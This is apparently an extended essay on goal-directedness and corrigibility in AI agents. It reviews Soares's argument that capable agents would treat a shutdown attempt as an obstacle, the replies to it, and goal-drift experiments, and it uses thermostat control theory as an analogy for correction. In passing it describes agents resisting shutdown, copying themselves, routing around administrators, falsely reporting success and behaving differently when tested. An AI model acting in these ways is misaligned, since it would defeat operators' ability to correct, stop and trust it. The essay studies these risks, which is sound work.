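In this example, the system that overcomes more obstacles is also easier to redirect. Flint's definition therefore doesn't imply that a robust system will resist every kind of human interference. His robot counteracts people who move the ball, but he describes no mechanism that would counteract people who edit its code. One reader pointed out, though, that a well-built AI should keep working if a server fails or some of its data becomes corrupt, and a mechanism that repairs corrupt code might also undo a deliberate edit.

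A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent is something that can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, the definition also covers infectious bacteria and runaway global warming, which are very different risks from AI and need different solutions. The condition also matters to the argument that an AI would resist its operators, because that argument concerns systems that can deal with obstacles nobody prepared them for.

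### Soares on wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made that argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition combines plasticity with persistence and doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. Soares borrows an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. We wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as if it had goals.

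Soares was replying to people who thought that large language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. He answered that the models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, were more or less the same fact. His argument has three premises:

1. A system that reliably completes long tasks in a large and surprising world needs a general skill at noticing obstacles, understanding them and getting past them, while it keeps to some target.
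2. That target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue or asked it to pursue.
3. A person who discovers this and tries to shut the system down is then "just another obstacle" to its target.

Soares concludes that the system would also apply its general skill to the person. He compares obstacles to wrenches thrown into a plan, and warns against building "generalized wrench-removers" before anyone knows how to give them the right targets.

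In an earlier comment, Soares had explained why he thought long tasks require this skill. A plan for twenty successive experiments, each with two possible results, would need instructions for over a million sequences of results (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The planner would also have to work out in advance what could be learned from each one. Keeping a reasoner running to respond to the actual results is far more practical. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report from Soares's institute, also starts from the difficulty of useful tasks such as novel science, and gives the novelty and diversity of the obstacles as one of its reasons.

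Soares admits that he gives even less argument for the claim about unintended targets. His example is human evolution. An observer of early humans might have thought they were trying to pass on as many genes as possible, because their desires for food, warmth and company had that result. The invention of birth control showed that this had never been their target. The example shows that a process can select for one outcome and produce creatures that pursue others, but not how often training an AI would do the same. An unintended target also doesn't have to be dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith disputes the worry that AI systems will have motives too alien to be safe.

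An unintended target explains why people would want to stop the system, but the system would have a reason to resist even if its target were the intended one. For example, shutting down an AI halfway through designing a bridge prevents it from finishing the design its operators asked for. A shutdown would be compatible with the target only if the target included stopping when told.

Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting "almost tautological", which is fair for part of his argument. If wanting an outcome means reaching it despite obstacles, then a system that completes tasks full of obstacles wants to complete them. But this is true by definition only for the obstacles in those tasks, so it doesn't follow that the system would also overcome an attempt to shut it down.

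### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, replied in the comments. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in Soares's sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. His main objection was that Soares was using the wrong sense of wanting. Language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions, could already change course when they met an obstacle. Christiano thought nobody disputed this, and that arguments about AI risk depended on something else.

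Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Leeds. The railway's website is down, so the agent finds another seller, and the morning trains are full, so it books an afternoon one. It has overcome two obstacles, so in Soares's sense it wanted a ticket to Leeds. Now the user asks for Manchester instead. One agent might cancel the booking and look for a train to Manchester, while another might keep trying to get the user to Leeds. Both handled the website and the full trains equally well, but only the second has the kind of want that worries Christiano.

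He wrote that arguments about AI risk rely "pretty crucially on your inability to control what the AI ...". If an agent pursues whatever its prompt specifies, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt. He objected that the argument switches between two meanings of "want". An AI that completes a long task "wants" to complete it by definition, but that definition doesn't imply that the AI "wants" anything enough to undermine tests and safety measures.

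Christiano thought more worrying wants might come from training, which rewards a system for good performance. A system that earns high reward in many different situations may come to want the reward itself, or something that regularly accompanies it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and saw no special link between it and long tasks.

Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, described how a system might complete a long task without its AI component having the final result as a goal. In his example, the task takes six months, and every hour a person rates the AI's latest actions by how useful they seem for the long-term objective. An AI trained on these ratings might aim only to take actions that the rater will approve of. Greenblatt acknowledged that this might greatly reduce performance. A further reply was that whether the system has a worrying goal depends on what one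 counts as the system. The language model alone may have no such goal, but the model together with a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step might have one. This is the boundary problem that Abel and colleagues raised with their example of a person holding a stick.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied to Christiano that whether a system has a goal is a separate question from whether people can change it. An AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, he said, but it would still want things. The first question is therefore whether a system that is skilled at long tasks will also have wants, and the second is whether people will be able to see and control them. He doubted that these wants would remain as visible and controllable if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error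 from rewards. Greenblatt also made an exception for agents that got most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

Kokotajlo was right about the definition. A thermostat has a goal even though anyone can turn its dial, and Flint likewise treats robustness and retargetability as separate properties. But this distinction weakens Soares's argument, because if a system can have a goal that people can easily change, showing that it has a goal doesn't show that it would resist them.

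Christiano's reply also leaves a gap, because a new prompt is only one way to interfere with an agent. An agent might switch to Manchester as soon as the user asks, but restart itself whenever someone closes the program while it is still working on Leeds.

The two sides ended closer together than they began. Christiano suggested that readers would learn more from examples of language-model agents achieving goals, together with a warning that as such agents became more competent, it would be increasingly frightening if they wanted something that conflicted with what people wanted. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly how he already explained the problem.

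They did not settle how to test the link between long tasks and wanting. One commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred, at least half the time, to one picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, he thought it 85 per cent likely that systems as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, could do it. Another commenter objected that almost the whole disagreement was over what "tool-like" means. Christiano's question suggests a partial test, which is to interrupt a system during a long task, ask for something else, and see what it does.

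### From obstacles met so far to people

The argument depends on the inference that a system that has compensated for the obstacles it has met so far will also compensate for people who try to stop it. A later review of Soares's post makes the point cautiously, saying "one might expect" the habit of routing around obstacles to extend to programmers attempting a shutdown. Like Braithwaite's predictions from past cases, the inference is reliable only to the extent that the new obstacle resembles the old ones.

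Interference by a person sometimes closely resembles an ordinary obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although they use it to show how learning makes behaviour more "wantlike". A digger wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. While one wasp was inside, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp changed her routine after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. A person was moving her cricket, but a wind that kept moving it might have produced the same change.

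The inference can fail badly, as a chess program shows. Soares himself says that a program that wins however its opponent moves behaves as though it had checkmate as a goal. It can handle an enormous variety of moves, all chosen by someone trying to stop it from winning. Yet an ordinary chess program does nothing to prevent its opponent from unplugging the computer. In a discussion of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, one commenter says a main reason such programs are safe is that playing chess doesn't require them to model anything beyond the board.

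Soares could answer that chess is too narrow, since his argument concerns systems that can deal with obstacles of any kind. This answer works better for some kinds of interference than for others. Suppose an agent that writes software can no longer open a folder. Its password may have expired, or an administrator may have decided to keep it out. If the agent has learned to look for another way in whenever access fails, and it cannot tell which has happened, it will try to get around the administrator too.

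A complete shutdown is a harder case for Soares's argument. A thermostat can respond to frost after the room has begun to cool, but a system can't respond to anything once it is switched off. To resist, it would have to act beforehand, for example by copying itself to another computer. *Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an AI that wants something as "anticipating obstacles" as well as adapting to changes. Anticipating obstacles is a stronger condition than returning to course after a push, and a system could anticipate delays and faulty parts without anticipating its own shutdown.

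Whether a system that has overcome past obstacles will also resist people therefore depends on whether the disturbances it can counter include what people do to stop it, and whether a correction obstructs its goal or replaces that goal. It also depends on whether the system needs a model of the person to resist, and whether it can pursue its goal strongly and still accept correction.

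## Which disturbances the definition covers

Sommerhoff and Braithwaite included a range of conditions in their definitions of goal-directedness, but people who informally call a system goal-directed often don't specify one. This leaves their claim incomplete, just as calling a watch water-resistant is incomplete without a depth, because a watch that survives rain may leak ten metres down.

### The chess program and its power supply

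An ordinary chess program can answer any legal move but does nothing to protect its power supply, because it chooses its moves by searching only through legal moves. It looks ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, so most games soon reach positions that are new to the program. The same search works there too.

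The program examines only sequences of legal moves, so it never considers a loss of power, and no move scores higher for making a power loss less likely. If the opponent unplugs the computer, somebody may plug it back in and re-enter the position. The program will then play as well as before, but the person, not the program, will have compensated for the disturbance.

A chess program on a laptop with a charged battery keeps running when the laptop is unplugged, but it plays no better than it would on a computer without a battery. A much weaker program on that laptop would keep running too. We can therefore extend the range of disturbances a system withstands to include power cuts without changing how it responds to an opponent's moves, and we can change how it responds to those moves without protecting it from power cuts.

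The table compares the chess program with a thermostat and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software). The coding agent entries describe a typical one, since these agents vary a lot.

| System | Noise | Failed tools | A rival's moves | An operator's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Corrects for draughts | Can't heat the room if the boiler breaks | Reheats the room if someone keeps opening a window | Follows the dial |
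| Chess program | Plays on from a position that someone has entered wrongly | Stops if the power fails | Responds to every legal move | Stops calculating on command |
| Coding agent | Usually ignores irrelevant text | Often finds another way if it sees an error message | May restore files that another program deletes | Depends on the agent |

If we ask only whether a system compensates for each of the four kinds of disturbance, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, and the definition allows all of them. Even if a system compensates for a wide range of one kind, the definition does not let us infer how it responds to the others.

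A single mechanism may let a system persist through different kinds of disturbance. For example, a laptop's battery keeps a chess program running whether a storm or a person has cut the power. Soares's argument that a capable AI would treat its operators as one more obstacle depends on a shared mechanism of this sort, and general planning is the most plausible candidate.

### How planning could extend the range

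Suppose an agent has to get a document to a colleague by noon. An agent with a fixed list of responses might try email and then the office chat, and it would be stuck if both were down. An agent that plans would look for any available action that gets the document there. It might send the document to a printer near the colleague's desk, and it could do this even if it had never met that combination of failures. It can handle any disturbance it can detect, as long as it can still find a way to reach its goal.

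The chess program also plans, but only about moves on the board. A coding agent works with text that may mention passwords, permissions, other programs and people, so its planning could cover far more. If a manager says not to send the document, the agent may be able to find a way around the manager as well. However skilled it is at planning, it could treat the instruction either as an obstacle or as a limit on what it may do, and whether it works around the manager depends on which.

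Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, say that a goal-directed policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) would need to adapt to new circumstances. One version of their goal-directedness score compares the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward and then a nearly optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. They computed such scores in small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. But they didn't change an environment while a policy was running, so they assumed adaptation without testing it.

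Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did introduce disturbances. They asked eight models to build towers from virtual blocks, and defined goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

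Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high on average. A model would reach 17 centimetres if it used its abilities fully, but it reaches only 16.5. It gains 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could reach from how well it did each part of the task separately.

In one task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being swapped for a random one, and each status update had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia. In another test, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

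The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which Everitt and colleagues took as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. If so, this supports the case for a range that extends from one kind of disturbance to another. However, three of the eight models, all Gemini, did not fit this order on the falling-tower test. The score also measures effort more than range, because a model that recovers badly from disturbances can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. The clearest shortfall, which had little to do with disturbances, was that models measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

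In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for a link between much simpler tests and practical work. They designed short artificial tasks to measure persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems in real software that a model has to fix. Scores on a simple adaptability task based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, and three other tasks had correlations above 0.8.

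A correlation of 0.95 means that the adaptability scores statistically account for about 90 per cent of the variation in SWE-bench scores (0.95² ≈ 0.90). But stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the two scores could rise together even if adaptability didn't help a model fix software. Brown and colleagues' predictions of SWE-bench scores also had large error bars. Fixing software presents many obstacles, but they don't normally include a person who wants the agent to stop.

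Experiments in which agents are trained to recover from faults test the extension more directly. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), agents trained to recover from tool failures scored 6.3 and 6.9 percentage points higher on robustness than the original model in two comparisons. The tests used tasks excluded from training, and the improvement remained when the experimenters removed a memory that listed alternative tools.

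Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, gave agents written guidance and tested them on six related tasks where it had not been used before. The agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. Two stronger models, Sol and Claude, had already completed the recoverable cases in an earlier experiment. Recovery extended to new tasks, but the disturbance was again a failed tool.

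Even the "failed tools" column has gaps. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes four faults: a tool responds too slowly, disappears, renames one of its inputs, or returns a wrong value in the right format. Only the first three produce an error message. Earlier studies had found silent errors harder to catch, and even an agent that plans well can't correct an error it doesn't detect.

The same weakness appears when the errors are the agent's own. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine leading models on 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that built on the agent's earlier code. The models often passed single steps but seldom completed a whole task. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. They resemble the thermostat that stops heating a cold room because someone has warmed its metal strip with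 a lamp.

### How training could make the range stop at an order

A sheepdog will go round walls and ditches to reach a flock but lie down when the shepherd whistles, because the shepherd has trained it to do both. Developers can similarly reward an AI agent both for finishing a task when a server fails and for stopping when a user tells it to. The agent may then become very good at getting round failed servers without learning to get round a user's instruction to stop. Its planning might help it to stop properly, for example by saving its work and closing the programs it has started.

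This reply to Soares has a limit, because an agent that has learned to stop does so only for a certain range of signals. A dog may ignore a stranger's whistle, and an agent that stops when a user types "stop" may not recognise a withdrawn permission as an instruction to stop. As with persistence and new kinds of obstacle, we can't assume that an agent will obey new kinds of order.

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its given goal, show how much a range can depend on details. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for a fictional company. The system prompt, the standing instructions given at the start, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pressed it towards the other goal, while colleagues at the company distracted it with unrelated technical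 questions. No message directly told it to change its goal.

The drift score compares a run under pressure with an undisturbed one. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding a few sentences that described this as the agent's "one and only goal" sharply reduced drift in the same models.

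While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues found that an email explaining how the agent could help pension funds by changing course influenced it more than a blunt demand did. They attributed this to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest.

Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. Three of the four models drifted substantially, even with the firmer prompt. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs with such a switch. The researchers suggest that an agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it was already doing, whereas returning from a temporary goal requires it to do something different. Their follow-up tests gave only suggestive support for this. If they are right, an agent can resist pressure out of something like habit, so its resistance is poor evidence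 of the general planning that could extend to people.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models and added other kinds of disturbance. In one, a model took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. In another, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from profit to emissions. In a third, a user message contradicted the system prompt from the start. The table gives the results for three of the models, including the standard version of Gemini.

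| Model | Messages pressing for another goal | Taking over from an agent that had drifted | Rewritten system prompt | User contradicts system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept its goal | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Kept the system prompt's goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept its goal | Drifted | Kept the old goal | Usually kept the system prompt's goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept its goal | Drifted | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |

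Qwen and Gemini behaved alike in the first two tests and differently in the last two, so their responses to pressure and inherited drift did not predict how they would respond when their instructions changed. Results also varied with the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer held firm against pressure when the task was to put emergency department patients in order.

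Menon and colleagues warn that agents more resistant to drift may also lack corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown by authorised operators and not to work against it. Their results don't show this link. GPT-5.1, the model most resistant to drift, also adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed. But this was a mild test of correction, because no message announced the change and the agent had only new instructions that didn't match its earlier actions.

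An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Menon and colleagues saw signs of such recognition in some of their transcripts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. If an agent's compliance depends on being watched, tests that it recognises will not show how it behaves when unwatched, however many are run.

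None of these studies varied whether an operator openly ordered the agent to stop in the middle of a task. In the falling-tower test, for example, nobody told the model to leave the blocks on the floor. Experiments with stop orders come closer to the question, but the most informative comparison would block the same step of a task once with a fault and once with an operator's order. If the agent looked for another route after the fault but stopped after the order, the range of disturbances through which it persists would include the fault and exclude the order.

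## Turning the dial and opening the window

Someone who wants a cooler room can turn down the thermostat's dial or open a window, but only turning the dial works for long. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, attributes the difference to where each act enters the control loop. Turning the dial changes the setpoint, which the thermostat follows, while opening the window introduces a disturbance, which the thermostat cancels by the same mechanism.

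### Regulation makes control possible

Ashby argued in 1956 that if a regulator is perfect, whoever chooses its target has complete control over the outcome.

Suppose an unheated house would settle at 12, 15 or 18 degrees, depending on the night, and its heater can add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. The owner sometimes wants 18 degrees and sometimes 21.

| Temperature without heating | Heat to add for 18 | Heat to add for 21 |
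|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 18 | 0 | 3 |

A regulator that follows the middle column keeps the house at 18 degrees on every kind of night, and the owner can have 21 by switching it to the last column. Without a regulator, an owner who leaves the heater adding 6 degrees gets 18, 21 or 24. He has chosen how much heat to add, but the weather still determines the temperature. A regulator that can be switched between the two targets needs four heater settings, while one with a single target needs three.

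Ashby described the regulator as part of a channel that transmits everything from the controller and nothing from the disturbances. *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 7* (Inquiry Into Inquiry, 2019) reproduces a passage from his book that illustrates the blocking of disturbances with two thermostats for a water-bath. He would test each for a day and prefer the one whose temperature record gave him no information about the heat or cold that had reached the bath. If someone had turned the dial during the day, the better thermostat's record would also show every turn.

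Ashby also noticed that "constant" and "varying" can describe the same behaviour. A searchlight that follows an aircraft swings across the sky while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. In general, a regulator that keeps *x* − *y* at zero by acting on *x* makes *x* copy *y*. A thermostat keeps the difference between the room's temperature and the dial setting near zero, and it can change only the temperature. When someone opens a window and the room cools, the boiler heats it back to the setting. When someone turns the dial, the thermostat adjusts the boiler until the room reaches the new setting.

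If the thermostat regulates the difference between the room's temperature and the dial setting, turning the dial disturbs that difference, and the thermostat compensates. If we say instead that it regulates the room's temperature, the same turn changes its target. The thermostat behaves the same way under both descriptions, so we can say whether a correction is a disturbance only after specifying which quantity it is supposed to disturb.

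### The loop equation

For a numerical example, we assume a heater that adjusts its output smoothly instead of switching on and off, and we measure temperatures after they have settled. The room and the dial both start at 20 degrees, and we measure every change from there.

- *y* is the change in the room's temperature.
- *r* is the change in the dial's setting, the reference.
- *d* is the disturbance, measured as the change it would cause in the room if the heater did not respond.
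- *n* is the error in the sensor's reading, so the sensor shows a change of *y* + *n*.
- *L* is the loop gain, the number of degrees of warming that the heater supplies for each degree by which the sensor's reading falls short of the dial.

*Controller Design* lists the dial, the disturbance and the sensor error as the three external signals that act on a feedback loop. According to *Feedback Fundamentals*, a disturbance drives the system away from the desired state, while a sensor error corrupts the information about that state.

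The measured shortfall is *r* − (*y* + *n*). The heater adds *L* times this amount, and the disturbance adds *d*, so

*y* = *L*(*r* − *y* − *n*) + *d*.

Collecting the terms in *y* gives (1 + *L*)*y* = *L*(*r* − *n*) + *d*, and dividing by 1 + *L* gives

*y* = *T*(*r* − *n*) + *S* *d*, where *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and *S* = 1/(1 + *L*).

*T* is the share of a dial change that reaches the room, and *S* is the share of a disturbance that reaches it. In *Multivariable Robust Control*, Schuster (2023) derives an equation of the same form for systems that control several quantities at once.

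With *L* = 99, *T* is 99/100 and *S* is 1/100, so the loop passes 99 per cent of a dial change and 1 per cent of a disturbance. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 16, *r* is −4 and the room cools by 3.96 degrees. If someone opens a window that would cool the room by 10 degrees without the loop, the room cools by 0.1 degrees. The table repeats the calculation for other gains.

| Loop gain *L* | Room after the dial goes from 20 to 16 | Room after the window opens |
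|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 9 | 16.4 | 19 |
| 99 | 16.04 | 19.9 |
| 999 | 16.004 | 19.99 |

Raising the gain makes the thermostat better both at holding its temperature when the window opens and at following the dial. In this model, one can't improve without the other, because *S* and *T* always add up to 1, so whatever reduces the window's influence increases the dial's. With a gain of 1, the thermostat is as bad at keeping its goal as it is at accepting a new one. Within the loop, then, persistence and correctability increase together, so strong goal pursuit doesn't always make a system harder to redirect.

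Telephone engineers used the same relation in the 1920s. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, Harold Black of Bell Laboratories had to design amplifiers that would lie on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years while their vacuum tubes slowly lost power. He gave them far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to remove most of it. Ageing tubes and changes in the power supply then had almost no effect on the signal. In the terms of the equation, the caller's voice was the reference, and the feedback that countered these disturbances also made the output follow the voice more closely.

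Real loops fall short of the table. Too much gain in a loop with delays produces growing swings, as in the cerebellar patient's hand. For signals that rise and fall over time, *S* and *T* are complex numbers, which record delay as well as size. Lanari points out in *Performance* that they still add up to 1 but their magnitudes need not. If the loop gain has a magnitude of 1 and the response lags by a quarter of a cycle, both magnitudes are about 0.71, so the loop passes most of a dial change and most of a disturbance. Power is also limited. A boiler already at full power can't offset any more cold or follow the dial up, though it can still follow the dial down.

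### The same intention at different entry points

The equation classifies an act by where it enters the loop, not by who performs it or why. William T. Powers, who learned to repair control systems during the Second World War and later applied their theory to behaviour, describes an example in *Living Control Systems*. A gun on a powered mount resists a push on the barrel so well that the barrel seems stuck, yet the operator can swing it from side to side by turning a knob between two fingers. Someone who wants the gun to point lower can therefore lower it by turning the knob but not by leaning on the barrel.

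A thermostat with a motorized radiator valve behaves in the same way. If someone who wants a cooler room presses the button that lowers the setting, the motor closes the valve. If he holds the valve partly shut instead, the room begins to cool and the motor pushes to open it. Pressing the button changes the reference and holding the valve is a disturbance, whether or not the person doing it owns the house.

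Switching the heating off sets *L* to zero, which makes *T* zero and *S* one. The equation becomes *y* = *d*, so the room temperature follows the weather. The thermostat neither resists being switched off nor obeys, because it no longer has any means of acting.

People use "correction" for all these acts when they talk about AI agents. If an agent is writing a report that its operator no longer wants, the operator might delete the draft, tell the agent to write something else, or close the program. An agent that takes its goal from its instructions might restore the deleted draft, as a thermostat reheats a room, and then readily abandon it when the operator gives a new instruction. Restoring the draft would show that deletion is a poor way to communicate with this agent, but not that the agent is incorrigible.

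### False readings

The reference and the sensor error appear in the equation only as *r* − *n*, so the loop responds to a sensor error as fully as to the dial. In the earlier case of a lamp that warms the sensor by 4 degrees, *n* is 4 and the room cools to 16.04, as it did when someone turned the dial down to 16. With a gain of 999, the room cools to 16.004, so the higher gain that reduces the effect of open windows slightly increases the effect of the lamp.

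In some machines, people set the reference by adjusting the sensor. A flush toilet refills its tank through a valve that closes when a float has risen far enough. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that if a light press on the lever lets out part of the water, the valve replaces it, but moving the float along its link to the valve changes the level at which the water stops. A toy that falls in and weighs down the float also changes the level. The plumber's adjustment and the toy's weight both act on the valve through the same link, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes them.

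Engineers treat sensor errors as a problem distinct from disturbances. *Regulation* has one input that perturbs the process and another that perturbs only the sensor. In *Control Theory and Practice*, Johansson lists keeping measurement noise out of the system as a design aim, alongside reducing disturbances and following commands. These aims conflict, because a loop that follows the command *r* closely also follows the measurement noise *n* closely.

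Lanari's remedy is to separate the signals by frequency. If commands change slowly and sensor noise changes quickly, a designer can give the loop a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones. This works for an ordinary noisy sensor, but not for a lamp that someone leaves on all evening, or for a forged command that someone makes change as slowly as a real one.

*Feedback Fundamentals* credits Isaac Horowitz, in 1963, with a design that sends the reference and the measurement to the controller by different paths. An additional filter *F* acts on the reference alone. The equation becomes

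*y* = *T*(*F* *r* − *n*) + *S* *d*,

and the dial and the sensor error are no longer interchangeable. A designer could use the separate path to smooth out sudden turns of the dial, or, going beyond a simple filter, to ignore turns by anyone without a key. But *F* has no effect on *n*, so the lamp still moves the room by 99 per cent of its error.

Recognising an authorised change therefore requires something the basic loop doesn't have, such as a lock on the dial or a second sensor to check the first. An AI agent has a similar problem when a request to stop might come from its operator or from text a stranger planted on a web page. Researchers have measured how agents trade off obeying their operators against ignoring planted text.

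### A planner that can reach the dial

So far the dial has stayed where people put it. Now suppose a woman wants the room to be 20 degrees and can reach the thermostat. Her flatmate turns the dial down to 16. She feels the room cooling and turns the dial back up.

Let her raise the setting by *M* degrees for each degree by which the room falls below 20, and let *p* be the flatmate's turn. The reference is then *r* = *p* − *M* *y*. With no other disturbance and no sensor error, the loop equation is *y* = *T* *r*, and substituting for *r* gives

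*y* = *T* *p*/(1 + *T* *M*).

If *T* is 0.99 and *M* is 99, the room's temperature changes by about 1 per cent of *p*. The flatmate's turn of 4 degrees cools the room by 0.04 degrees, and the dial ends up at about 19.96. Without the woman, the thermostat cooled the room by 99 per cent of the same turn. The thermostat itself hasn't changed, but it is now inside a second loop, which counteracts a turn of the dial like any other disturbance.

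Powers thought that nervous systems consist of many such layers, in which higher control systems act by setting the references of lower ones. He estimated that the lowest layer has 600 to 800 small systems, each controlling the strain in a tendon. He argued against reference signals that skip a layer, because the system would cancel them as disturbances. The flatmate's turn of the dial skips a layer in this sense, because it changes the thermostat's reference without changing what the woman wants.

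A thermostat can't turn its own dial back, because its only output goes to the boiler. An AI agent may be able to edit the file that contains its instructions, start another copy of itself or talk its operator out of a change. These abilities give it access to the dial, but it would resist a change only if it also had a target that stays the same when the dial moves. If the woman wanted the room to be at whatever temperature the dial showed, she could still reach the dial but would have no reason to touch it. Some proposals for safe AI try to protect the dial by removing either the access or the fixed target.

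### Powers on references set from within

Powers believed that organisms have no dial. He wrote that in natural control systems "there are no externally manipulable reference inputs". A user sets a machine's reference, but an organism's reference comes from processes inside it. On this view, anyone who tries to make an animal or a person do something can act only on what it perceives, and it will counteract whatever moves its perceptions away from its own references.

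Powers blamed Wiener for hiding this. In Wiener's 1948 diagram of a control system, an arrow marked "input" enters from the left. The arrow represents the reference, and the sensory input is at the point where the feedback path leaves the output. Psychologists took the arrow for a sensory stimulus, and he thought this misreading had allowed them to go on treating behaviour as a response to outside causes.

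Powers's best illustration is an experiment in which a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor next to a mark on a screen. The experimenter records any distance between them as error. But the subject could decide to keep the cursor an inch to the left of the mark, just as a navigator may hold a compass reading several degrees off the intended course to allow for magnetic deviation. The subject would then not consider that distance an error, and would counteract any attempt to push the cursor back to the mark. The experimenter could only stop the experiment and persuade the subject to aim at something else. Experiments like this normally run smoothly because subjects agree to follow the instructions, and Powers complained that the usual analysis leaves out this agreement.

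Powers supported the general claim with a short calculation. An organism's action is *K* times the sum of its reference *r* and its perception, which is *E* times the sum of its action and a disturbance *d*. *K* is large because organisms amplify small errors into forceful actions, and *E* is around 1 or less because the environment doesn't amplify anything. With *K* = −99 and *E* = 1, the perception is −0.99*r* + 0.01*d*. These are the numbers for the thermostat with a gain of 99, except for a minus sign that comes from the way Powers set up the loop. He concluded that organisms control their environments and not the reverse.

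The mathematics supports this for outcomes but not for actions. With the same values, the organism's action is −0.99(*r* + *d*), so a disturbance affects it as strongly as the reference does. A crosswind hardly moves a car out of its lane, yet it determines how the driver holds the wheel. Powers remarked that a driver can work out the strength of the wind from the position of his own hands. Someone who knows which variable a person is trying to control can therefore get particular actions from him by disturbing that variable. Powers's example of a parent who rewards good behaviour with chocolate syrup has the same structure. He fairly pointed out that the child is controlling the supply of syrup and that the method works only while the child wants some, but the parent still gets the good behaviour.

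Powers was more persuasive about what happens when two systems control the same thing. Suppose a room that would otherwise be at 18 degrees has a heater set to 20 and a cooler set to 16. If each has a gain of 9, the room stays at 18 while the heater supplies 18 degrees of warming and the cooler 18 degrees of cooling. If each has a gain of 99, the room is still at 18, but each supplies 198 degrees, or its maximum if that is lower. Powers thought human violence arises this way, because people are very good control systems and treat one another's efforts as disturbances. He recommended that people who live together learn to tolerate some error.

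High gain helps a person who wants a different result if she can turn the dial, because the system will keep the result close to her new setting. If she can only push on the result itself, high gain makes the system resist her more strongly.

However, Powers's claim that references are inaccessible from outside is too strong. An infection can raise the temperature that a patient's body maintains, and the patient then shivers until his temperature reaches the new level. Powers could reply that the infection works through the body's own processes, but so would any outside influence on a reference. In his theory, the environment can also change an organism's references more slowly. He thought that if an organism's basic needs go unmet, its control systems reorganise at random until those needs are met, much as Ashby's homeostat changes its connections. It is still plausible that organisms have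 no simple, reliable input by which someone else can set their goals.

### Which picture fits an AI system

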